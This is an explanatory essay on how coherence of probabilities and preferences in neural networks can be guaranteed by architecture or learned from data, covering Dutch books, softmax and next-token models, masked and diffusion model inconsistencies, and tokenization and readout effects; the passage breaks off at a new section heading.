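# Coherence Guaranteed by Architecture and Coherence Learned from Data

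## What coherence is, and what it means to build it in

In probability theory and decision theory, an agent is coherent if its probabilities are consistent with one another and so are its choices. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, can be coherent because of how it computes its outputs, or it can learn coherence to some degree from training data. For example, a system is incoherent if it gives probability 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. If it treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 0.70 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the system spends 1.30, gets 1 back, and loses 0.30 whether or not it rains.

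Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, or a sure loss. Probabilities that sum to less than one are just as exploitable, because the opponent can take the other side of each bet. In *On the Probability Concept*, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti (1933) worked through both cases for a contest that can end in a win, a draw or a defeat. At betting ratios of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, a competitor takes in 110 lire and owes 100 whatever the result. At 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, the competitor pays 90 and collects 100. The competitor can guarantee a profit in this way unless the ratios sum to one.

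### Coherent probabilities and coherent preferences

The probability axioms, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, require every probability to lie between 0 and 1, a tautology to have probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two mutually exclusive claims is true to equal the sum of their probabilities. "Rain or no rain" is a tautology, and rain and no rain are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities must sum to 1. Assigning 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain therefore violates the axioms.

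De Finetti's theorem connects the axioms with the bets. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) states that an agent's probabilities for a finite list of events avoid sure loss exactly when they all agree with a single probability measure, defined on those events and every combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not". One direction of the proof is short. If every price comes from one measure, each bet at those prices has an expected payoff of zero under that measure. So does any bundle of those bets, which means that no bundle can lose in every possible case. Andrews also uses the theorem to measure how incoherent an agent is by the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit of total stake. For the rain forecasts this is 0.15, since the agent loses 0.30 on two tickets with a stake of 1 each.

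An incoherent agent can avoid losing money by refusing to bet, and a generous opponent could reverse the bets and give it a sure gain. It seems best to treat the Dutch book as a symptom. The underlying fault is that the agent has given two conflicting answers to what is really one question. De Finetti himself took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency.

Preferences can conflict in a similar way. An agent (anything that chooses among options) might like B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefer A to C. If it starts with A, it will swap A for B and B for C, then pay a small sum to trade C for A. It now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. This "money pump" is the usual argument for transitivity, the rule that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A second rule, completeness, requires that the agent be able to rank any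 two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a theorem that preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive exactly when each option can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always favours the option with the higher number. A system that must always pick one of two options automatically has complete preferences, at least if its picks count as its preferences, but those preferences may not be transitive.

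Utilities of that sort give only an order. To deal with chances one needs to know how far apart the options are, and lotteries supply the measurement. If a traveller is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, her worst option, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 Bangkok sits at 0.75. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

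EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries maximise the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if an option ranks between a worse one and a better one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change how the two are ranked.

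People readily violate Independence. Many would take a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but would also take a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function yields both choices. People have long argued about whether such choices are irrational and whether capable agents must end up obeying the axioms, but the definition of coherence doesn't depend on either answer.

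### Built in, learned, or added from outside

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A property holds by construction when the way the network computes its output makes it hold for every setting of the weights. Anyone can test a proposed guarantee by giving the network random weights and checking whether the property still holds.

The rain forecaster could be designed in two ways. The first design computes a single number p between 0 and 1 for rain and reports 1 − p for no rain. The second takes any sentence and assigns it a probability without considering other sentences. With random weights, the first might report 0.83 and 0.17, which is worthless as a forecast but sums to 1. The second might give 0.83 to "It will rain tomorrow" and 0.41 to "It will not rain tomorrow", which sum to 1.24. One such failure proves that coherence is not built in. A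 pass is weaker evidence, because an untrained network may output roughly 0.5 for every sentence and look coherent by accident. The first design's formula proves that its two probabilities always sum to 1, since p + (1 − p) = 1 for any p.

In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee of the same kind for a much wider family of rules, which covers any list of linear inequalities on a network's outputs, including inequalities that change with the input. Their final layer passes on the raw output if it satisfies every inequality. Otherwise, the layer computes a set of candidate points on the boundary of the permitted region and outputs the permitted candidate nearest to the raw output. Two inequalities can express the rule that a pair of probabilities sums to one, and in the layer's simplest setting raw answers of 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.55 and 0.45. The guarantee holds whatever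 the network's weights are. The layer can require a lot of computation, because m inequalities can produce up to 2ᵐ − 1 combinations for it to consider. It can still approximate any target function that obeys the rules, provided the underlying network could. In the group's experiments, networks with the layer had no violations and a mean squared error 73.33% below that of a network trained with penalties.

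The sentence-by-sentence forecaster may also become nearly coherent through training. This is learned coherence, which is approximate and holds only where training has produced it. Ordinary training encourages it only indirectly. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual objectives score each answer on its own, so no term compares the answer about rain with the answer about no rain. It acknowledges that agreement can still emerge if the data are regular, the model is flexible enough and coverage is wide enough.

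Developers can do more to make a model follow a rule, either by arranging the training data to respect it or by adding a penalty for breaking it. Min and Azizan's *HardNet* (2024) reviews attempts of the first kind and finds that they don't guarantee the rules will hold for arbitrary inputs, especially those far from the training data. Outputs often broke the rules slightly even on familiar inputs. Zhao and colleagues note that penalties can work well in practice but don't guarantee that the model will follow the rule.

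Coherence can also come from a procedure around the model. A short program could ask the sentence-by-sentence forecaster both rain questions, receive 0.7 and 0.6, divide each by 1.3 and report roughly 0.54 and 0.46. With random weights, the reports would still sum to one (unless both of the model's numbers were zero), so the whole system passes the test although the model inside it fails. Anyone who queries the original model directly still gets 0.7 and 0.6, so it matters whether a claimed guarantee covers the model or the whole system. Such corrections may also give worse answers than a built-in layer would, because the model was trained without them.

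Whether coherence is built in or learned affects how well people can predict capable AI systems. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) connects rationality with explaining and predicting an AI's behaviour, and through that with safety. If coherence is built in, an analyst who models a system as maximising some utility can count on such a utility existing wherever the guarantee applies. Learned coherence may fail in unfamiliar situations, where a wrong prediction could do harm.

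### One stored object behind every answer

Systems with built-in coherence nearly always compute all their answers from one stored object. For probabilities, the object is a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. Suppose a table gives rain with wind a probability of 0.2, rain without wind 0.1, wind without rain 0.3, and neither 0.4. Then rain has probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, no rain has 0.7, wind has 0.5, and wind given rain has 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. These answers cannot contradict each other, because each is a sum of cells in the same table or a ratio of such sums. A network could produce the four cells with a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Setting the network's weights at random would then change every answer without creating a contradiction. However, the table grows quickly, and for thirty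 yes-or-no claims it has more than a billion cells.

Pres and colleagues would like a language model's factual predictions to rest on something comparable, an internally consistent "world state". A model might learn such a state even if its architecture doesn't require every answer to be computed from it.

For preferences the stored object is a list of utilities, and here one can state exactly what the list guarantees. Write d(A,B) for the strength of an agent's preference for A over B, with a negative number if it prefers B, so that d(B,A) = −d(A,B). The loop condition for three options is

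d(A,B) + d(B,C) + d(C,A) = 0

and it holds exactly when some utility function u gives all the differences, d(A,B) = u(A) − u(B) and likewise for the other pairs.

One direction follows from simple algebra. If the differences come from u, the sum is u(A) − u(B) + u(B) − u(C) + u(C) − u(A), which cancels to zero.

Conversely, if the sum is zero, we can construct u by setting u(C) = 0, u(A) = d(A,C) and u(B) = d(B,C). These definitions give the correct differences for the two pairs that involve C. For the remaining pair, u(A) − u(B) = d(A,C) − d(B,C) = −d(C,A) − d(B,C), which equals d(A,B) by the loop condition. So u reproduces all three differences. We could set u(C) to zero because adding a constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged.

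If d(A,B) = 2, d(B,C) = 1 and d(C,A) = −3, utilities of 3, 1 and 0 fit. If d(C,A) is +1 instead, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A; the sum is 4, and no utilities fit. The loop condition can also fail when the order is transitive. If d(A,B) = 2, d(B,C) = 1 and d(A,C) = 1, the agent ranks A above B and B above C, but the loop sums to 2, so no utilities match the strengths of its preferences. A network that gives each option a single score and compares options by subtraction satisfies the loop condition whatever its weights. The reward models used to train language models commonly have this kind of output layer.

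### What a guarantee covers, and what it leaves open

The proof extends to any number of options if the agent compares every pair. One option serves as the zero point, and it is enough to check each triangle that contains it. If some comparisons are missing, checking triangles is not enough. Suppose six options form a ring, and the agent compares only neighbours and prefers each option to the next by 1. There are no triangles to check, yet the preferences around the ring sum to 6. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) splits ranking data into a part that fits a single score and parts that do not. It calls this kind of inconsistency harmonic, meaning that it has no cycles locally but is cyclic as a whole.

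Every guarantee has a scope, the set of questions, inputs or options over which it holds. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers linear rules that are written down beforehand, vary continuously with the input and can be satisfied by at least one output. The scope can also be narrower than it looks. Suppose the p and 1 − p design accepts any sentence and reports p for the sentence and 1 − p for its denial. Given "It will rain tomorrow", it reports 0.7 and 0.3. Given "It will not rain tomorrow", it reports 0.6 and 0.4. Each pair sums to one, but the system has given 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. This allows a sure loss of 0.30, because the guarantee only constrains the two outputs for a single input.

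A coherent system can also be wrong. For example, a network that has learned nothing can pass the random-weights test. De Finetti compared the laws of probability with formal logic, which can't establish whether Socrates is a man or a tree, only that if he is a tree and trees are snakes, he is a snake. Andrews makes the same point about agents that maximise expected utility, whose probabilities and utilities "could both be terrible". Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is separate from coherence and requires data on what happened. A forecaster can be well calibrated on many events but incoherent, or coherent but poorly calibrated.

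Repairing an incoherent forecast makes it slightly more accurate. One way to score a forecast is to add up its squared errors, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for no rain scores 0.45 on a wet day and 0.65 on a dry day. The corrected forecast of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.405 and 0.605, so it does better either way. But this gain is small compared with the error of a bad forecast. A coherent forecast of 0.01 for rain and 0.99 for no rain scores 1.96 on a wet day.

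## What softmax and next-token prediction guarantee about strings

Most language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_V))

Softmax exponentiates each token's score, which always gives a positive number, then divides by the total. No token therefore gets a probability of zero, and the probabilities sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

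That is one distribution for one position. An autoregressive model gets the probability of a whole string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) calls this a left-to-right factorization. Written out, it is the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_(L−1))

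If "the" has probability 0.1 as the first token and "cat" has probability 0.02 after "the", then "the cat" has probability 0.002.

The probabilities of all strings of length L sum to one. When we add the probabilities of strings that differ only in their last token, the softmax probabilities of that token sum to one, leaving the probability of the beginning they share. Repeating this for each earlier token gives a total of one. The same argument shows that the probability of any beginning equals the total probability of its continuations to length L. Both properties hold for any weights, so the architecture guarantees them. In effect, the network defines a joint distribution over strings without storing a table of their probabilities.

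### Why next-token predictions cannot conflict

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, y and n, and every sentence has two words. The joint distribution is a table of four probabilities, for yy, yn, ny and nn, which must sum to one, so only three are free. A next-token model supplies three probabilities: that the first word is y, that the second is y if the first was y, and that the second is y if the first was n. Any three such probabilities multiply out to exactly one table and can be recovered from it, and the model supplies no fourth number that could be inconsistent with them.

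A masked language model learns to predict hidden tokens from the tokens on both sides. For two-word sentences with two possible words in each position, it gives four probabilities, one for the first word given each possible second word and one for the second word given each possible first word. If all four are to fit a single probability distribution over sentences, any three determine the fourth, but nothing in the network enforces this.

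*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) gives the general count for strings of length L over a vocabulary of size V. The joint distribution has V^L − 1 free numbers, and a next-token model supplies exactly that many, so its probabilities cannot contradict each other even before training. A masked model that hides one token at a time supplies L × (V^L − V^(L−1)). For ten-word sentences over y and n, that is 5,120 numbers for a distribution that has only 1,023 free numbers. Hiding several tokens at once adds more.

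The count only shows that a conflict is possible. For an actual one, suppose a masked model gives these probabilities:

- P(x₁ = y | x₂ = y) = 0.8
- P(x₁ = y | x₂ = n) = 0.5
- P(x₂ = y | x₁ = y) = 0.6
- P(x₂ = y | x₁ = n) = 0.5

From the first two numbers, the odds of y in first place are 4 to 1 when the second word is y and 1 to 1 when it is n, so a second word of y multiplies the odds by 4. From the last two, a first word of y multiplies the odds of y in second place by 1.5. These two multipliers must be equal in any joint distribution, because both equal P(yy)P(nn) / (P(yn)P(ny)). Therefore no joint distribution fits all four numbers.

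An opponent can turn this into a sure loss for the model, using bets that are cancelled if their condition fails. At the model's own prices, the opponent sells it 45 tickets that pay 1 if x₁ = y given x₂ = y, and 62 that pay 1 if x₂ = y given x₁ = n. The opponent also buys from it 52 tickets on x₁ = y given x₂ = n, and 35 on x₂ = y given x₁ = y. If the sentence is yy, the model wins 45 × 0.2 = 9 on the first bet and loses 35 × 0.4 = 14 on the last, a net loss of 5. It also loses 5 if the sentence is yn, ny or nn.

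The loop condition detects the same fault. We can place the four sentences at the corners of a square so that neighbours differ in one word. Each of the model's numbers then determines the logarithm of the ratio between two neighbours' probabilities. If a joint distribution exists, these log ratios are differences in a single function, log P, so they sum to zero around the square. Here they sum to ln 4 − ln 1.5, or about 0.98.

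The next-token model has a coherent joint distribution, but using it to fill a gap can take an impractical amount of computation. Computing the answer that the distribution implies means adding up the probabilities of every way of filling the gap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and five missing tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ ways. A masked model can predict each missing token in one pass.

### The rectangle test

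In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (May 2026), Sana, Wolf and colleagues checked such squares in five trained models. They took passages from the MS MARCO text collection and picked two positions in each. For each position they drew a replacement from the model's 50 most likely predictions, which gave four versions of the passage. Two routes lead from the original to the version with both tokens changed, depending on which token changes first. For each route they added up the model's log-ratios for the two steps, and the deviation was the difference between the totals. They tested 300 squares per model.

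| Model | Type | Parameters | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked | 110 million | 0.644 |
| BERT-large | masked | 335 million | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 125 million | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 0.735 |
| ModernBERT-base | masked | 150 million | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 | next-token | 124 million | 0.000 |

Deviations of 0.644 and 0.798 correspond to factors of about 1.9 and 2.2, so the two routes' estimates of how much likelier one passage is than another typically differ by a factor of around two. GPT-2's deviation must be zero because each of its log-ratios is the difference between the log-probabilities of two whole strings, so both routes give the same total. This control shows only that the test works as it should.

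The result agrees with older measurements. Young and colleagues built 7,431 sets of four word pairs in context, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". For each set, they computed one of RoBERTa's probabilities from the other seven and compared it with the model's direct output. The mean gap in log-probability was 0.836 for the base model and 0.792 for the large one. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model also trained to fill in hidden text, gave different answers to 14% of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the input was masked in two different ways.

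Sana and colleagues attribute the incompatibility to the training objective itself, which seems too strong. If a model predicted every hidden token with exactly the frequencies in its data, its predictions would be compatible because they would all come from the data's distribution. It is more accurate to say that the architecture doesn't require compatibility and that training has not produced it. It is unclear whether larger models come closer to compatibility. The larger BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse than the smaller ones in the 2026 test, but the larger RoBERTa did slightly better in the 2023 test. All of these models are small by current standards.

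### Models that fill in tokens in any order

Incompatible predictions matter more now that developers use masked models to generate text. A masked diffusion language model starts with every position hidden and reveals tokens over several steps, in any order. According to *From Interface to Inference* (2026), developers have scaled such models from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, and companies have built their own.

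The order in which a model fills in words can change the probability of the finished text. Suppose a model fills in two words from the left, giving the first a 0.6 chance of being y and, given that y, the second a 0.5 chance. It then produces yy with probability 0.30. If the same model fills in from the right, giving the second word a 0.5 chance of being y and, given that y, the first a 0.8 chance, it produces yy with probability 0.40. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, calls these order-specific products "pseudo-joints" and the logarithm of their ratio the local curl, which here is ln(0.30/0.40) ≈ −0.29.

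Kim proves that all orders assign the same probabilities to a block of text exactly when the curl is zero for every pair of positions, every pair of tokens and every partial filling of the block that can arise. This holds because repeatedly swapping neighbours can turn any order into any other. Each swap changes the log-probability by one curl, so the gap between two orders is a sum of curls. Kim also proves that the curl is zero for a model that has learned its data perfectly. Real models have limited capacity and see few of the possible masking patterns, so Kim expects some curl in practice but reports no measurements.

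*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a diffusion model's predictions can be incompatible. The paper tested LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, counting the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy over six tasks averaged 56.8% when the model revealed one token at a time, most confident positions first, and 58.5% when it went from left to right. On a reading-comprehension task from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the accuracies were 60.2% and 65.1%, respectively. If the model's predictions had been compatible, both orders would have given every option the same probability, and the accuracies would have been identical.

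Turok and colleagues also offer the simplest repair, a deterministic rule for choosing the next position. The rule may depend on the tokens already in place and the network's confidence. Each string can then be generated in only one order. To compute its exact probability, one replays the generation with the string's own tokens and multiplies their probabilities. The proof that the probabilities of all strings sum to one carries over from left-to-right models, because softmax still normalizes each step.

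A network with such a rule therefore has one joint distribution by construction, but a different rule gives a different distribution. The network's direct predictions for a hidden word can still conflict with this joint distribution. The method also doesn't cover rules that choose positions at random, or samplers that hide tokens again after revealing them. With exact scoring, diffusion models at the largest budget tested needed 9.4 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss, down from 15.9 times with the older approximate score.

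Other proposed repairs change the network. Kim suggests a training penalty on curl. This would reduce conflicts without ruling them out, and it could suppress asymmetries that help the model. A more ambitious proposal is to learn a single function that scores whole strings and derive every prediction from it. The predictions would then be compatible by construction, but turning the scores into probabilities requires summing over all strings, which is impractical with a real vocabulary.

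Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, train a model to choose its generation order along with its predictions. They report that it models language better than several other diffusion models. This training helps the model find a good order, but it doesn't make different orders agree. Young and colleagues collected predictions under up to ten masking patterns and took the answer with the single highest probability, which often improved accuracy but also left the underlying conflicts in place.

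Diffusion models have a further problem when they reveal several tokens in one step to save time. They draw each token separately, as if the tokens were independent, and *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) notes that in general they are not. If the training data contain only yy and nn, in equal numbers, a perfect model gives each position a 0.5 chance of y. Filling both positions at once then yields yn or ny half the time, though neither occurs in the data. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) reports a failure of this kind in a model trained on a toy dataset. The probabilities of the four strings still sum to one, so the distribution is coherent, but it does not match the data, and removing curl would not correct it.

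### Probability that leaks to endless strings

So far every string has had a fixed length. Real models decide when to stop by producing a special end token, and normalizing each step is then not quite enough. Suppose the chance of stopping at step t, if the text has not stopped earlier, is 1/(t+1)². The chance of getting past the first step is 3/4. The chance of getting past the second as well is 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3, and after T steps it is

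(T + 2) / (2(T + 1))

which approaches 1/2 as T grows. Every step has a proper distribution, yet all the finite strings together have a probability of only 1/2. The other half goes to strings that never end.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a model still defines a probability measure if infinite strings count as possible outcomes, so its probabilities are consistent. Treating them as a distribution over finite strings alone would be a mistake, because the text would then be certain to be finite and yet have probability 1/2 of being finite.

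A model is called tight if it gives endless strings zero probability. Du and colleagues state that a model is tight if and only if its chances of stopping at each step, averaged over all the texts that could have got that far, add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. In the example they add up to about 0.64, so endless strings have positive probability. With a stopping chance of 1/(t+1), the sum is infinite, and the chance of continuing past step T is 1/(T+1), which goes to zero. A model can therefore be tight even if its chance of stopping goes to zero, as long as it does so slowly enough.

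Softmax alone doesn't guarantee tightness, even though it always gives the end token some probability. Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network, a model that updates an internal state as it reads each token. In their example, the state grows by 1 at every step. The chance of stopping at step t, counting from zero, is 1/(eᵗ + 1), so finite strings receive only about 0.70 of the total probability.

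Standard transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, meet the condition. Du and colleagues prove this for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, whatever its weights. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors entering the first layer stay within a bounded region. Each layer maps a bounded region to another bounded region, however long the text is. The final scores are therefore bounded too, so softmax always gives the end token a probability of at least some fixed ε above zero. The chance that the text hasn't ended after t steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. The proof relies on softmax's outputs being strictly positive, so it doesn't apply to sparse alternatives that can assign a probability of exactly zero. Texts can still be very long. If ε is one in a billion, the average length could be as much as a billion tokens.

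### When the decoder drops the end token

The guarantee also assumes that the system samples from the model's own probabilities, and many systems don't. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling considers only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling considers only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. If a method always excludes the end token, the text never ends, even though the model gives endless texts zero probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that this can happen with all three methods, and with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once. Their proof constructs a tight model that always ranks the end token last.

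Non-termination also seemed to happen in practice. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages by greedy decoding. In 37.91% of cases, it reached the 500-token limit without stopping. This doesn't prove that those texts would have gone on forever, but the human-written continuations were rarely close to that long. The model was small and dates from 2019, so the figure isn't an estimate for current models.

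For top-k and nucleus sampling, the remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. The sampler is then at least as likely to stop at each step as the model, so if the model is guaranteed to stop, the sampler is too. Greedy decoding needs a change to the model. Welleck and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with one in which the end token's probability rises at every step towards 1, so that it eventually becomes the most likely token whatever the weights. With this layer, none of GPT-2's continuations reached the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

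## Why guaranteed string probabilities do not make answers agree

The chain rule keeps a next-token model's string probabilities consistent, but the answers people read from them can still conflict. Suppose a language model is asked "Is it true that it will rain tomorrow?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. In a fresh conversation, it is asked "Is it false that it will rain tomorrow?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. These are consistent as string probabilities because they are conditioned on different prompts. But as probabilities of rain and no rain, they add up to 1.3, so someone who bought a bet on each at those prices, with each bet paying 1 if it won, would lose 0.30 whether or not it rained.

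### Two prompts and no axiom between them

Call the two prompts A and B. The model gives P(yes | A) = 0.7 and P(yes | B) = 0.6. Suppose that each prompt opens one text in a million. Then, per million texts, the expected number that begin with "A yes" is 0.7, with "A" followed by anything else 0.3, with "B yes" 0.6, and with "B" followed by anything else 0.4. A single distribution over texts can have all four of these values, and the same is true for any other pair of answers. A next-token model's probabilities after one prompt can be set independently of those after the other. This independence prevents its string probabilities from conflicting, but it also means that neither answer constrains the other.

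The same point can be made with bets. A bet on what follows A is cancelled if the text begins with B, and a bet on what follows B is cancelled if it begins with A. No text begins with both, so the two bets are never active together and an opponent cannot combine them into a sure loss. By contrast, bets for and against rain tomorrow are both active and exactly one pays, so an opponent can combine them into a sure loss if their probabilities don't add up to one.

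Treating the strings as claims about the weather requires two assumptions. The first is that "yes" after A means rain and "yes" after B means no rain. The second, which is much stronger, is that the probability of writing "yes" represents the probability of the claim. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely might answer "yes" every time, and a model that imitates this forecaster perfectly would give "yes" a probability of 1. The axioms require the probabilities of the two "yes" answers to sum to one only under both assumptions, and the architecture provides neither.

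Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) found this gap in *ConTestS* when they instructed models to fill in blanks. They measured the joint probability of two neighbouring words in two ways, filling either the first or the second blank first. A next-token model's string probabilities would give the same result for both orders, but each order used different prompts, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The autoregressive models gave conflicting joint probabilities, and the conflicts grew with model size.

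Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, explicitly connect token probabilities to claims. They assign each prediction the proposition that a certain token is an acceptable continuation of a certain text, and use logical formulas to state how these propositions should relate. For example, two paraphrases should accept the same continuation. Raw token probability is a poor measure of acceptability because all the acceptable words share a total of one. "A computer is not an airplane" is true, but a small model with 135 million parameters gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", because thousands of other words would also fit. The method therefore raises each probability according to the apparent number of plausible continuations. With this correction, Richardson and colleagues found systematic failures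 on negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency, and larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones. These results depend on the chosen correction, as any such test depends on some way of getting from tokens to claims.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a different route. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, and do the same for every way of disagreeing. The model's credence in p, meaning how strongly it believes p, is then

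cr(p) = agree(p) / (agree(p) + disagree(p))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.1 and "no" 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to evasive replies, the credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Dividing by 0.8 guarantees that the shares for agreeing and disagreeing with this one question sum to one. It doesn't guarantee that cr(p) and cr(not p) sum to one, because cr(not p) comes from the answers to a separate question. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave this second requirement out of their definition of credence, since they regard it as a standard that a believer can fail to meet.

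### One answer in several wordings

Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing also deals with a second difficulty, that one answer can have many wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a toy example in which the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat". The model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4, so "cat" scores higher than "dog" even though words for the right animal total 0.6.

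*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss by adding up the probabilities of each option's unlisted synonyms. According to the paper, the split can't change the chosen answer if the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the loss is 0.3 and the gap is 0.1. It would meet the condition with 0.6 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.2 for "puppy".

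Adding up the probabilities of synonyms would fix the example, but the model's distribution over strings doesn't specify which strings are synonyms, so someone has to decide. That decision depends on the question. "Puppy" is the same answer as "dog" if the question is which animal barks, but a different answer if the question is how old the animal is.

### One text in several tokenizations

Even a single wording usually corresponds to more than one string of tokens. A tokenizer might turn "the" into one token, but the vocabulary also contains "t" and "he", which spell the same word. The number of ways to divide a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the canonical tokenization, and the training data contain only that one, but softmax still gives every other division some probability.

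The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, but people normally score only the canonical one. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, note that these scores can sum to less than one over all texts. Their measurements imply that the shortfall can be large. For Llama 3.1 8B, restricting the distribution to canonical strings and rescaling it lowered the average number of bits needed to encode a Penn Treebank sentence from 161.5 to 160.1. This reduction is the same for every string and equals the negative base-2 logarithm of the original total, which was therefore about 2^(−1.4), or 0.38. Each noncanonical split is unlikely, but a long text has many places where one could occur.

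The error matters much less when comparing one text with another. The 1.4 bits are under 1% of the text's total negative log-probability. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the full sums over tokenizations and found that omitting these sums changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases. According to *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), exact probabilistic reasoning over all tokenizations is provably hard, but the probability of the canonical tokenization is close to the text's full probability in practice.

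Vieira and colleagues also built the property into the model, using an output layer that gives probability zero to any token that would make the string non-canonical and rescales the rest. The model therefore puts all its probability on canonical strings, whatever its weights. Fine-tuning two GPT-2 models with this layer gave only a slightly better fit than ordinary fine-tuning.

Tokenization can matter much more when it changes the tokens in the question. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave three models the same prompts, divided into tokens in random ways. Averaged over 27 languages and six tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell by 23.8% from its level with standard tokenization. The drop was smaller for the other two models, at 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B and 11.4% for Qwen3-8B. Performance in English was comparatively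 stable. Ordinary users don't have this problem because a fixed tokenizer always divides the same text into the same tokens. That consistency is guaranteed by construction, but only until a developer changes the tokenizer or an attacker supplies tokens directly.

### Readouts that disagree

Even when the question, the answer and the tokens are all fixed, there are several ways to get a probability from the model. One is to take the probability of the answer's tokens. Another is to ask the model to write down how confident it is. Each depends on further choices, such as what text comes before the answer.

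Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much the preceding text affects the probability of an answer's tokens. They took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, kept each answer and its written confidence unchanged, and measured the token probabilities in different contexts. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which also asked the model to state its confidence.

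The change affected how the scores ranked answers as well as their scale. AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one (0.5 for guessing), rose from 0.568 to 0.757 for the token score but stayed at 0.702 for the written confidence. So the written confidence was the better guide in the first context, and the token score was better in the second. The better readout clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. If an analyst reports "the model's probability" without giving the prompt and the readout, readers will find it hard to know what was measured.

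### Ten linked questions about one case

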